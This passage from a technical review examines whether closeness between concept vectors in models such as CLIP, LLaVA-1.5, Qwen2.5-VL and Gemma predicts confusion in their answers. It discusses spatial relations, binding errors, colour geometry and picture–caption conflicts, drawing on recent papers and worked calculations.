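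LLaVA-1.5 also did much better than CLIP on spatial questions about ordinary photographs from two standard collections, COCO and GQA. It scored between 82% and 96%, while CLIP stayed close to 50%.

The near-perfect scores depend on offering only two options. When Li and colleagues asked whether an object was to the left of, to the right of, on or under another, LLaVA-1.5 was right on 62.1% of single photographs in set A, compared with 28.9% for CLIP. It got all four photographs in a group right only 14.6% of the time, compared with 0% for CLIP. A model that can separate left from right when asked about those two relations may still confuse them with others.

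### The merged vector was not the one the model used

The cosines in the table compare CLIP's summary vectors, which LLaVA-1.5 never receives. It receives patch tokens instead. These must differ somewhere between the two photographs, because the model's answers differ, and they may differ considerably.

A researcher could easily miss the difference among the patches too. Suppose that moving the mug changes 60 patches, whose cosine between the photographs falls to 0.5, while the other 516 stay the same. The average cosine over all the patches is then

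(516 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 576 ≈ 0.95

so the two grids look almost identical on average, although a tenth of the patches have changed a great deal.

Li and colleagues tested whether the patch tokens mattered by retraining LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary token as its image input. For comparison, they also retrained the normal version using the same lower-compute method. The model got 68.9% of the What'sUp pairs right with patch tokens and 8.7% with the summary token alone.

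Both versions had the same kind of language model, so a powerful readout was not enough to separate left from right in the summary vector. The 8.7% result doesn't prove that the vector had lost the difference, because a different training method might have recovered more. The method evidently mattered, since the normal version also did worse after this retraining than the released model. Still, the experiment shows that LLaVA-1.5 succeeds on these photographs mainly by using patch tokens, so its success is only weak evidence that a model can distinguish two nearly identical vectors.

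CLIP's training gives some reason to expect the summary token and the patch tokens to differ. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) points out that CLIP's loss depends only on the summary token's final vector, so training never directly requires the final patch tokens to match anything in a caption. The paper argues that this makes the patch tokens weak at matching local content to text. They can still hold information about where things are, and LLaVA-1.5's connector and language model learn to use it.

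### What the question adds

The question also affects how much of each patch reaches the answer. Suppose the patch token over the mug has a component of +1 when the mug is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and the other 575 patches have 0 there. A plain average over the patches gives +0.0017 or −0.0017. Attention instead takes a weighted average, and the weights come from a softmax over scores that depend on the token collecting the information. If the question gives the mug's patch a score 8 higher than the others, its weight is

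e⁸ / (e⁸ + 575) ≈ 0.84

and the component that arrives is +0.84 or −0.84, almost 500 times as large. The question leaves the activations at the image positions as they were and changes only how much the later tokens take from each of them. CLIP's summary token also collects information from the patches by attention, but it has to do so without any question, so it cannot favour the mug over everything else in the picture for that reason.

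An experiment with a converted LLaVA-1.5 supports this explanation. Li and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and trained the model to produce a single vector for a picture and a question, and to match that vector with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. The instruction was to represent the image with a given question, such as whether the mug is to the left or right of the plate. The converted model got 95.1% of What'sUp pairs right with the question included, and none right when the instruction asked only for a representation of the image.

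The same happened on MMVP, but to a lesser degree. The converted model got 30.0% of pairs right with the question and 9.3% without it, while CLIP got 14.0%. On MMVP-VLM, a related set of 135 pairs with captions in place of questions, the converted model got 37.8% and 11.9%, while CLIP got 20.7%.

This result also corrects the first version of the paper, which suggested that CLIP fails because it reduces every match to a dot product between two vectors. The converted model also uses a dot product but succeeds, at least when it has the question. Li and colleagues conclude in the published version that such models outperform CLIP even under the same cosine-based test.

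They also attribute part of LLaVA-1.5's advantage to position embeddings in the language model. They tested CLIP-like models that weight image patches by how well they match a caption and then pool them, with and without extra position information. Pooling loses the order of the patches, as in the two-patch example, unless each patch includes information about its position. They also had to turn off the routine random mirroring of training images, because a model trained on mirrored photographs with unchanged captions learns to ignore left and right.

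### Attempts to repair CLIP

LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in its training data, its language model and the tokens it uses. Li and colleagues gave CLIP each of these advantages in turn. The table shows the results on the left/right photographs in set A.

| Model | Single photographs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| with LLaVA-1.5's training data | 50.5% | 2.0% |
| with that data and reversed captions | 50.5% | 1.0% |
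| with that data and a stronger text encoder | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| with all three | 49.5% | 2.9% |

Reversed captions, usually called hard negatives, are copies of the true captions with "left" and "right" swapped, and CLIP has to learn to score them lower. Neither training with these captions nor using a stronger text encoder from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, helped. SigLIP, a similar model from Google, did no better, and letting its image encoder change during training made little difference.

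Only the combination of the stronger text encoder, the reversed captions and an unfrozen image encoder raised pair accuracy significantly. But accuracy on single photographs didn't improve, so the model had probably not learned the relation. A model will show the same pattern if it starts giving the two photographs different answers but swaps them as often as it gets them right.

These experiments were small compared with CLIP's original training. Li and colleagues trained for five epochs in much smaller batches of 512, and acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. Only five or six captions in a typical batch had a left/right phrase. Without reversed captions, the model could usually tell these captions apart by the objects they mentioned.

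Contrastive training can teach models left and right under easier conditions. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) trained small CLIP-style models on artificial scenes. Each scene had two correct captions, such as "X is on the left of Y" and "Y is on the right of X", and the test was whether these two scored highest. The models learned the relations, and some attention heads in the image encoder came to favour one side of the picture. It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs from the internet, but CLIP's training objective evidently does not make its failure to distinguish left from right inevitable.

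Nor does a cosine of 0.995 make failure inevitable. Let a and b be the vectors of the two photographs, scaled to length 1, and let t and s be the vectors of their correct captions. CLIP gets both right if

a · (t − s) > 0 and b · (t − s) < 0

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives a condition that has to hold in every successful case:

(a − b) · (t − s) > 0

At a cosine of 0.995, the distance between a and b is √(2 − 2 × 0.995) = 0.1. If the two captions have a cosine of 0.98, the distance between t and s is 0.2. The product can then be as large as 0.02, or 2 after multiplication by CLIP's factor of 100, which would be enough to give each correct caption a probability of 73%. The product reaches this maximum only if the difference between the captions points in the same direction as the difference between the pictures. If the two differences are at right angles, CLIP fails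 however far apart the pictures are.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) provides direct evidence of such a mismatch for another distinction, binding. A bag-of-words model treats a caption as an unordered list, so it cannot tell which colour belongs to which object. Linear probes could read the correct pairings from both CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors, but the two kinds of probe used different directions. A single linear transformation of the text vectors raised the cosines between the directions to 0.65–0.78 and improved CLIP's matching.

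The two experiments tested different distinctions, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 8.7% that LLaVA-1.5 scored with the summary token alone. CLIP's summary vector may make it easy to recover which object is red but hard to recover which is on the left.

Another remedy does not use the summary vector. Without further training, *ABE-CLIP* (2025) compares each word's vector with every patch, averages the cosines for the best-matching patches, and then averages over the words. This suits matching "red" with the patches over the cube, but it would not necessarily help with the mug, because "mug" and "plate" match patches equally well in both photographs. The score depends on how well the patches match, and it reflects their positions only to the extent that the vectors encode them.

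### What the encoder may still lose

LLaVA-1.5 does much worse on MMVP than on What'sUp. In Li and colleagues' tests, it answered correctly for 61.7% of single pictures and for both pictures in 25.3% of pairs. If every reply chose one of the two options, these figures imply that it got both answers right in 38 of the 150 pairs, one right in 109 and both wrong in only 3. The pair score is about what guessing would give, but a model that guessed would also get both wrong about as often as both right. LLaVA-1.5 usually gave the same answer to both pictures, but when its answers differed, both were correct in 38 of 41 cases.

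So the model detects at least some of the differences, but they often don't change its answer. To measure how many it detects, Li and colleagues used a more lenient test, which a model passes if it favours the first answer more strongly for the first picture than for the second. This removes the effect of any general preference for one answer. For CLIP, the condition is approximately (a − b) · (t − s) > 0. CLIP passed on 64.0% of the 150 pairs and LLaVA-1.5 on 73.3%, which are 3.4 and 5.7 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

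The summary vectors of CLIP-blind pairs therefore retain some of the difference between the images, even though Tong and colleagues chose the pairs for their high similarity. However, a model that could tell 47% of the pairs apart and guessed on the rest would score about 73%, so the information that LLaVA-1.5 needs may be missing, or too hard to extract, in around half of the pairs.

Changing how the model chooses its words also helped. Li and colleagues applied a method called M3ID, which runs the model with and without the picture and compares the log-probabilities of the next word, l(with) and l(without). When the model isn't confident, it uses

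l(with) + (e^(0.15t) − 1) × (l(with) − l(without))

where t is the number of the word in the answer. The correction increases the picture's influence, and it grows from a factor of 0.16 at the first word to 3.5 at the tenth, by which time the model may be relying more on its own text. Pair accuracy on MMVP rose from 25.3% to 31.3%.

Tong and colleagues had tried to supply more visual detail by giving the language model interleaved patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2. Li and colleagues report that this model also scored 31.3%. An improvement from adding a second encoder therefore doesn't prove that the first had lost the information, since changing only the decoding improved the score as much.

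There is also evidence that further training can improve the encoder. In *GenHancer*, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's encoder further with the help of a small image-generating model, and beat earlier methods by 6.0% on MMVP-VLM with OpenAI's CLIP. They report that vision-language models also benefit from the improved encoder. These results are consistent with the original encoder either losing detail or keeping it in a form that is hard to use.

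LLaVA-1.5 uses the same image encoder as CLIP but isn't always better at telling images apart. Li and colleagues found that it and similar models did about as well as CLIP on one benchmark of small image changes and worse on another, although CLIP was used to build the second. CLIP has also learned many rare concepts from the web, but vision-language models see too few examples of these concepts to connect them with words.

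### Similar in what respect?

Identifying CLIP-blind pairs requires comparing two image vectors, which CLIP's training never does directly. Some researchers have concluded that distances between images in CLIP are poorly calibrated. If they were right, the 0.95 threshold would mean very little. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, argue that the training does determine these distances.

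The opposing argument considers a single caption. In two dimensions, suppose the caption's vector is (1, 0) and two images both have a cosine of 0.6 with it. Each image could be at (0.6, 0.8) or at (0.6, −0.8), so the two could coincide or be far apart. A second caption at (0, 1) removes the freedom, because its score must be either 0.8 or −0.8. In general, if T is a matrix of d caption vectors in d dimensions and S contains their scores with all the images, the image vectors X satisfy

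S = T Xᵀ, so Xᵀ = T⁻¹ S

and the similarities between images follow from X. The captions have to be linearly independent for the inverse to exist. If they are nearly dependent, small errors in the scores can also become large errors in the distances, so the equation guarantees a unique answer but not a well-calibrated one.

Herzog and Wang also compared CLIP with encoders whose training does compare images. In a simple collection of cat and dog photographs, they used each image to search for others of the same species. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100 on this task, and 99.3 when they searched with text instead. DINOv2 scored 81.8 on the image search and the newer DINOv3 scored 84.3, so CLIP's text-based training can't be the cause of the low image-to-image scores. A cat picture and a dog picture may share a sofa, a pose or a style, and an encoder that records those things will count them as similar.

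In SigLIP and SigLIP2, many pairs of images from the same category were less similar than some pairs from different categories. The similarity distributions were almost the same in the two models, although only SigLIP2's training includes an image-to-image objective.

One remedy is to measure similarity only along the directions in which the vectors for category names vary most. For the large CLIP model, this raised the average retrieval score over thirteen datasets from 53.7 to 61.3. But it lowered scores by 2.3 points for finding driving scenes with the same weather, and by 1.0 for finding scenes with the same time of day, because discarding the other directions removed background detail that these tasks needed.

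If this is correct, a CLIP cosine above 0.95 reflects something real about two pictures, but it combines everything the encoder represents into one number. A DINOv2 cosine below 0.6 doesn't establish that CLIP missed something, since the two encoders may give different weight to the same details. Herzog and Wang tested search and classification, not question answering, and they say their experiments don't strictly rule out misalignment. They didn't test whether CLIP-blind pairs are a special case.

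### Which differences can be read at which depth

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on more recent models in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They made pictures that combine different objects, with each object visible through a different cue. One picture might show a cat in its left half and a bicycle in its right half. In other pictures, they placed one object in front of another, printed the name of one object over a photograph of another, or gave each object its own colour channel. They also combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another, or split pictures into the amplitude (strength) and phase (alignment) of their component waves.

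They then trained a linear probe on all the image tokens at each layer of four models to identify the object behind each cue. Guessing would be right 6% of the time for most cues and 10% for colour. Just after the pixels enter the encoder, accuracy was only 13–32%. It rose through the network and peaked late in the encoder or early in the language model. The peaks differed greatly between cues:

| Cues | Highest probe accuracy |
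|---|---|
| left and right, top and bottom, object and printed word | 96–99% in every model |
| foreground and background | up to 86% |
| coarse and fine detail | up to 72% |
| amplitude and phase | up to 62% |
| red, green and blue channels | up to 49% |

A probe can almost perfectly separate the contents of the left and right halves of a picture using the internal states of recent models. This is easier than judging whether a mug is to the left of a plate, because the probe only has to identify what is in each half.

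Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder, so its language model receives a simple transformation of the pixels. A linear probe could recover very little from this input (14–30% accuracy), and accuracy peaked around the ninth layer. Nothing after the input adds information about the picture, so the later layers must have made information already in the input easier for a linear probe to recover. In the other models, probe accuracy was never highest at the connector, and for foreground and background in Qwen3.5-9B it was 11 points below the peak there. Probing only the connector would have underestimated what the model represents.

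The probe results mostly agreed with the models' behaviour. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a model report a particular cue. They reached 99.8–100% for the left or right half, but no more than 76% for foreground or background. For amplitude, the average over the four models rose only from 0.3% to 2.2%.

A weak probe result can underestimate how much information the encoder holds. The front object appeared in a random corner, so a linear probe can identify it only if the network has already combined what is in each corner with which object is in front. Gavrikov and colleagues also added 32 learned vectors to the patches in the frozen encoders of two models. The models then reported the intended object, foreground or background, 97–99% of the time. The information must have been in the picture, and the existing weights must have been able to extract it, although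 the added vectors also enter the language model and may have helped there. The same method failed completely for amplitude, which may be lost or may only need a different method to extract.

### A collapse that nobody tested in the outputs

Language models can show a similar overlap for text. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared three pairs of topics in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and in BERT, an older text encoder. They took 100 sentences per topic, averaged the final-layer activations over the words of each sentence, and divided the average cosine distance between topics by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation by this measure.

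For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT. Two related fields, information security and the theory of computation, were still clearly separate, with ratios of 1.36 and 1.51. Hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election were the pair with almost no separation, with a ratio of 1.01 in both models.

Two groups with the same average can still differ in how they spread, so Ponde and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which record how the activations vary together:

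F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / [ (‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖) / 2 ]

This is 0 if the two spreads are identical. It was between 1.2 and 1.3 for the academic pairs. For the tweets it was 0.42 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.49 in BERT. Randomly relabelling the tweets gave a difference at least that large 2.5% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 13% of the time in BERT, so the tweets give only weak evidence of a difference in spread.

Ponde and colleagues suggest that separation declines as concepts become more ambiguous to people. But the academic topics also differ in vocabulary, while the tweets all concern one election. One tweet labelled as hate reads, in full, "Worship of dictator trump." Similar subject matter or doubtful labels could cause the collapse in separation without any general weakness in how the models represent hate speech.

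The ratio can also hide a usable difference. Suppose activations vary independently and equally in each of GPT-OSS-20B's 2,880 dimensions, and the two groups differ along just one of them, by δ standard deviations. When all the vectors have about the same length, cosine distance is proportional to squared distance, so the ratio is

(2 × 2,880 + δ²) / (2 × 2,880)

In 2,880 dimensions, a ratio of 1.012 corresponds to a δ of about 8.3, enough for a linear probe to sort the tweets almost perfectly. But real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions. With 50 dimensions, δ would be about 1.1 and the best probe would be right about 71% of the time. The reported ratio is compatible with either result, and Ponde and colleagues note that classification can still be possible without separation.

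They put an instruction before each tweet to classify it as hate speech or not, but only to see whether the activations would separate, and the activations still overlapped. They averaged the activations over the tweet's own words and did not record the model's answers, so it is unknown whether GPT-OSS-20B can tell these tweets apart despite the overlap or also confuses them in its answers.

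## Does closeness between concepts inside the model predict confusion in its answers?

LLaVA-1.5 can tell the left and right mug photographs apart even though their summary vectors in CLIP have an average cosine similarity of 0.995. High cosine similarity therefore doesn't force a model to confuse two concepts, but it could still make confusion more likely. Testing this requires many pairs of concepts that vary in closeness and a task the model sometimes gets wrong.

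Savietto and colleagues ran such a test on three open vision-language models: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

### Vectors for coloured shapes

They first computed a concept vector for each of 36 coloured shapes (six shapes in six colours). For each coloured shape, they made 81 pictures of a single object on a white background, placing it somewhere different each time. They then averaged the activations at the connector's output across those pictures and centred the averages.

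Two objects that share a colour or a shape have more similar vectors than two objects that share neither, and it hardly matters which colour or shape they share. This suggests that each vector is close to a sum of a colour part and a shape part:

v(red square) ≈ v(red) + v(square)

If all the parts had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the cosine would be 0.5 between a red square and a red circle, and 0 between a red square and a blue circle.

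Such a code is compact, since twelve parts cover 36 combinations, but it can make binding difficult, meaning that the model loses track of which colour belongs to which shape. A red square and a green circle add up to red + square + green + circle, and so do a green square and a red circle. If later layers add up the activations from the whole picture, they can't distinguish the two scenes. People make similar mistakes, called illusory conjunctions, when they have to look quickly. They may report a red circle after seeing a red square and a green circle.

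### Looking for a purple heart

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in the models of that time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even with 50 other objects in the picture. A green L among red Ls and green Ts is harder to find because every other object shares its colour or its shape. Accuracy on that task was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

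The models counted best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. In scene descriptions, they made the most errors when there were many sets of three objects in which one shared its colour with a second and its shape with a third. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X.

Savietto and colleagues adapted the search task for models whose activations they could read. Each picture had between 2 and 40 distractors, and half also contained the target. They asked the models whether the target, such as a purple heart, was in the picture. They varied the proportion of distractors that shared exactly one feature with the target, from none to all. For each picture, they recorded the highest cosine between the target's vector and any distractor's. They then grouped the pictures by this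 value and correlated it with the accuracy in each group.

| Model | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

Accuracy fell in all three models as the nearest distractor's vector got closer to the target's. The models more often missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent, such as a purple heart in a picture with a purple star and a blue heart. The result isn't circular, because the vectors came from pictures of single objects and the errors from crowded pictures.

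The correlations may overstate the effect because they are calculated across groups of pictures. If accuracy fell evenly from 95% to 80% as similarity rose from its lowest to its highest value, and the pictures were spread evenly across that range, the correlation across group averages would be −1. For individual pictures, the correlation between similarity and a correct answer would be only −0.13, because most of the variation in correctness is among pictures with the same similarity. A correlation of −0.97 therefore shows that the decline is regular, but not that it is steep or that the vectors can predict which pictures a model will get wrong.

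It's also unclear how much the vectors add to what anyone can see in the pictures. The similarity between two vectors depends mostly on whether the objects share a feature, so the highest cosine largely reflects whether the picture contains a distractor with the target's colour or shape. A researcher could predict much of the decline from that without reading any activations. A harder test would compare distractors that all share one feature with the target. Same-colour pairs and same-shape pairs form separate clusters of similarity, so the test could show whether the kind with more similar vectors also causes more errors.

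### Where binding goes wrong

A binding error doesn't have to mean that the model has lost track of which colour belongs to which shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of this information an image encoder keeps. Their scenes each had 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Let O be the list of which combinations are present and Z the encoder's output. They define binding information as

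I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before anyone looks at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimated the second term from the errors of trained probes. H(O) was 39.9 bits, equivalent to about 40 yes/no questions with evenly balanced answers.

The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from DINOv2's summary token, while a probe that used attention recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patch tokens. Almost all the information about the pairings was therefore available in the patch tokens, which most vision-language models receive.

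A linear probe on the summary token recovered only 14.3%. After subtracting what follows from knowing which colours and shapes are present, it recovered less than 1% of the remainder, while the best probe recovered 42.4%. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that linear probes could read pairings from CLIP's vectors, but these scenes were very crowded and the encoder was different. Huang and colleagues also point out that the model may not use the information their probes can decode.

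Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked at how Qwen2.5-VL collects the information. During a search, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each object fills one patch, and the question gives a patch a score of 4 for each feature that matches "purple heart". A purple heart then scores 8, a purple star 4 and a green circle 0. With 40 green circles as distractors, the heart's share of the attention is

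e⁸ / (e⁸ + 40) ≈ 0.99

With 40 purple stars and blue hearts instead, it is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 40e⁴) ≈ 0.58

If there is no purple heart, the purple stars and blue hearts receive all the attention. The language model then gets a mixture that contains a lot of both purple and heart.

If this is the cause, a model should do better when it handles objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 2,000 search scenes. One version answered immediately, while the other first listed objects one by one with their coordinates, colour and shape. No training scene had more than one target, and both versions became almost perfect on scenes with one. When the researchers added more copies of the target, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed objects kept its accuracy. Its attention to distractors was also much lower than the original model's.

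The same happened with counting. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, the version that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy on pictures with more than 10, while the other version still did well.

These results suggest that similar vectors cause errors mainly when the model has to check all the objects at once. The evidence is weaker because the training could change every weight in the model, so it could have changed the vectors too. Measuring the cosines again after training would show whether the vectors had moved apart or the model had learned to use them better.

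The errors could also have another explanation. According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), vision-language models track objects partly through codes for their positions, and these codes are weaker when the objects share features. Similar vectors and weak position codes would then occur in the same pictures, so a correlation between vector similarity and accuracy couldn't separate their effects.

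### Does the model use these vectors?

Savietto and colleagues checked this by steering. To make a model treat red as blue, they changed the activation h of every image token to

h′ = h − (h · r) r + (h · r) b

where r and b are the vectors for red and blue, each of length 1. This removes the red component and adds the same amount of blue, so tokens with no red component don't change. They tried it on 60 photographs of real objects, ten for each of six colours, and swapped each colour for the five others. A swap succeeded if the model then named the new colour.

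They compared class averages, computed as described above, with the directions learned by probes trained to detect whether a colour was present in a synthetic picture.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe detects the colour | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Swap succeeds with the probe's direction | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Swap succeeds with class averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

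In two of the models, a direction that was almost perfect for reading a colour was almost useless for changing it. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned shortcuts. For example, suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves c. Its direction is (1, −1), although the colour affects only the first entry. The difference between the class averages is (2, 0), which is the direction in which the activation changes with colour. The cosine between two probe directions may therefore be a poor measure of how close the concepts are in the model.

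Class averages also worked for whole objects in two of the models. In synthetic scenes, the researchers tried to turn one object into another, such as a red square into a blue triangle. An attempt succeeded if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. The success rate was 78.1% in Qwen2.5-VL and 75.3% in Gemma 3, but only 35.9% in InternVL2.5. Changing the shape of objects in real photographs succeeded much less often, at 19.7%, 25.8% and 1.1% respectively. Savietto and colleagues point out that shape is less clear-cut in real photographs, where a cloud might count as heart-shaped.

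The formula also shows how closeness limits steering. After the swap, the component along r is

h′ · r = (h · r)(b · r)

so if red and blue had a cosine of 0.5, half of the original red component would remain. Two very similar concepts would be hard to swap in this way, even if the model used both vectors.

Steering is good evidence that the models use the colour vectors. It is weaker evidence that overlap between vectors causes search errors, because the researchers didn't change the overlap itself. To test this directly, they could move the vector for a purple star closer to the one for a purple heart and count the mistakes.

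### The crowded greens

Colours vary continuously, so they allow a finer test than coloured shapes do. Savietto and colleagues made pictures of a single square in 100 hues, spaced evenly around the colour wheel of HSV, a common system for specifying colours on a computer. A model's vectors for these pictures form a closed loop but are unevenly spaced. The vectors for hues that people call green lie close together, so two clearly different greens can have more similar vectors than two other colours the same number of degrees apart on the wheel.

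Savietto and colleagues compare this to categorical perception in people, who tend to find colours within one category more alike than colours from different categories. They leave open whether the model's colour words cause the crowding. Some of the crowding may come from the HSV scale, since equal steps on it don't look equally large to people, and a wide stretch of the wheel looks green.

They then tested whether this spacing matters for answers. The models received one image with 4 to 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and a second image with a single colour. They had to name the square with the most similar colour. The researchers measured confidence by how far the logit of the chosen letter was above the average of the others:

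separation = l(chosen) − average of l(others)

They calculated the same kind of separation for the colours themselves, once using the cosines between concept vectors and once using distances in hue. The first two rows of the table give the correlation with the model's confidence. The last two show how often the model chose the closest colour by each measure.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
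|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Confidence, from hue | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Choice, from vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Choice, from hue | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

The vectors predicted confidence much better than hue did, but they were hardly better at predicting the choice. This makes sense if the loop mostly keeps the colours in order but changes the distances between them. Suppose the single colour is green, and the two nearest squares are 10 and 40 degrees away in hue. If both are also green, their cosines with it might be 0.98 and 0.95. In a less crowded part of the wheel, the same two steps might give 0.95 and 0.60. The nearer square is the closer match by either measure in both cases, but the gap in cosine is much smaller among the greens, while the gap in hue is the same.

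"Confidence" here means, unusually, the separation between the chosen colour's logit and the average logit of the other options. This separation can be larger when the probabilities are more evenly split. With four options whose logits are 10, 10, 0 and 0, it is about 6.7, although the first two options each have a probability of 50%. With logits of 10, 5, 5 and 5, it is only 5, although the first option has a probability of 98%. The measure of similarity has the same form. Comparing the top two options would better test whether close vectors make the model's choice of colour less certain.

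A colour scale based on perceived differences between colours would also be a fairer comparison than hue, and might reduce the vectors' advantage. Vectors from a later stage of the model might do better. Savietto and colleagues analysed only the vision output, and note that representations in the language model may explain some of the remaining failures.

### When the picture and the caption disagree

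In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied a different kind of confusion. They gave four vision-language models pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. The models often reported the wrong one. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when asked for the caption, while on some datasets Qwen2.5-VL often reported the caption when asked about the image.

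The models still represented both the object in the picture and the object in the caption. After the early layers, linear probes could recover both with very high accuracy. In the last layers, probes could also detect almost perfectly whether the two matched.

Hua and colleagues then tested which of the two differences was more prominent in the activations. They used k-means, a method that sorts activations into clusters without any labels, and scored how well the clusters matched the objects in the pictures and the objects in the captions. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The gap between them is positive if the activations cluster mainly by the source that the question asks about. These are four of the results for Qwen2.5-VL:

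| Pictures | Question about | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | image | 0.57 | 91.7% |
| Pascal VOC | caption | 0.50 | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | image | −0.28 | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | caption | 0.81 | 98.4% |

On Pascal VOC, the clusters changed with the question, but on CIFAR-100 they followed the caption whatever the question was, and the model usually misidentified the image. Across all combinations of model, dataset and question, the gap in the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94.

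This relationship is strong, but it is less surprising in the last layer than it would be earlier, because the model has almost produced its answer by then. If it is about to output "cat" for every picture with a cat caption, we should expect its activations to cluster by caption. The clusters might therefore reflect the answer more than they explain it. Before the last layer, a feature can matter without being prominent, as the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network showed.

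Hua and colleagues also changed the activations. Each layer's attention has several heads, which work in parallel and collect different information. Multiplying the output of one head by 10 made Qwen2.5-VL favour captions. On Pascal VOC, its accuracy for images fell from 91.7% to 73.5% and the gap fell from 0.57 to 0.17. Amplifying another head made it favour images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy for images rose from 34.5% to 47.5% and the gap rose from −0.19 to −0.02.

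Clearer clusters don't always lead to better answers. A third head generally helped the model report whichever source the question asked for, but on captions about the colours of birds, amplifying it lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 73.2% even though the gap rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.52.

### Two models with the same geometry

Two further studies found that models can arrange concepts in almost the same way and still behave differently. This is compatible with the search experiment, which compared concepts within one model, where they share a readout. Two models have different readouts, F₁ and F₂, so even if a concept produced exactly the same state H in both, F₁(H) and F₂(H) could differ. For example, one model might use a component of H for left and right while the other did not.

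The measurements also differ, because representational similarity analysis compares whole tables of distances, and the distance between two concepts is only one entry in each table. Two tables can match almost perfectly even if only one of the systems separates a given pair, as in the mug and bowl example.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, distinguish between representational and functional equivalence. Two sets of vectors are representationally equivalent if a suitable transformation turns one into the other. For example, if the dot products between all pairs of concepts are the same in two models, a linear map that preserves every distance turns one model's concept vectors into the other's. Two models are functionally equivalent if they perform equally well on a task and make the same mistakes.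 According to Gideoni and colleagues, representational equivalence usually leads to functional equivalence but doesn't guarantee it.

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared seven language models with vision-language models built from them. The models were given written descriptions of scenes and questions that required knowledge of categories, such as whether a scene with a dog contained any mammals. A model had to answer this correctly and also reject four wrong categories. Although the test contained no pictures, the vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs.

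The difference didn't seem to come from better knowledge of the categories. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Qin and colleagues also compared the vectors that each model uses to score words at the output, after a transformation designed to bring out hierarchies such as dog, canine and mammal. In every pair, the two models' tables of similarities between these vectors had a correlation of at least 0.95.

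Differences appeared once the words were in context. In the one pair of models they analysed this way, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, they compared the activation at "dog" in the description with the activation at "mammal" in the question. When these two activations were more similar than those for "dog" and the wrong categories, the model was more likely to answer correctly, and in most layers this relationship was stronger in the vision-language model. Closeness therefore helped predict behaviour, but only when they measured it during the task. It predicted correct answers rather than confusion because the model had to connect the two concepts instead of keeping them apart.

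Even the small differences between the vocabularies may matter. The two pairs with the largest improvements also had the lowest correlations, 0.95 and 0.96, although seven pairs are too few to establish a pattern. Qin and colleagues say their analyses don't provide causal evidence. The vision-language models had also trained on additional text, so the improvement might not come from the pictures.

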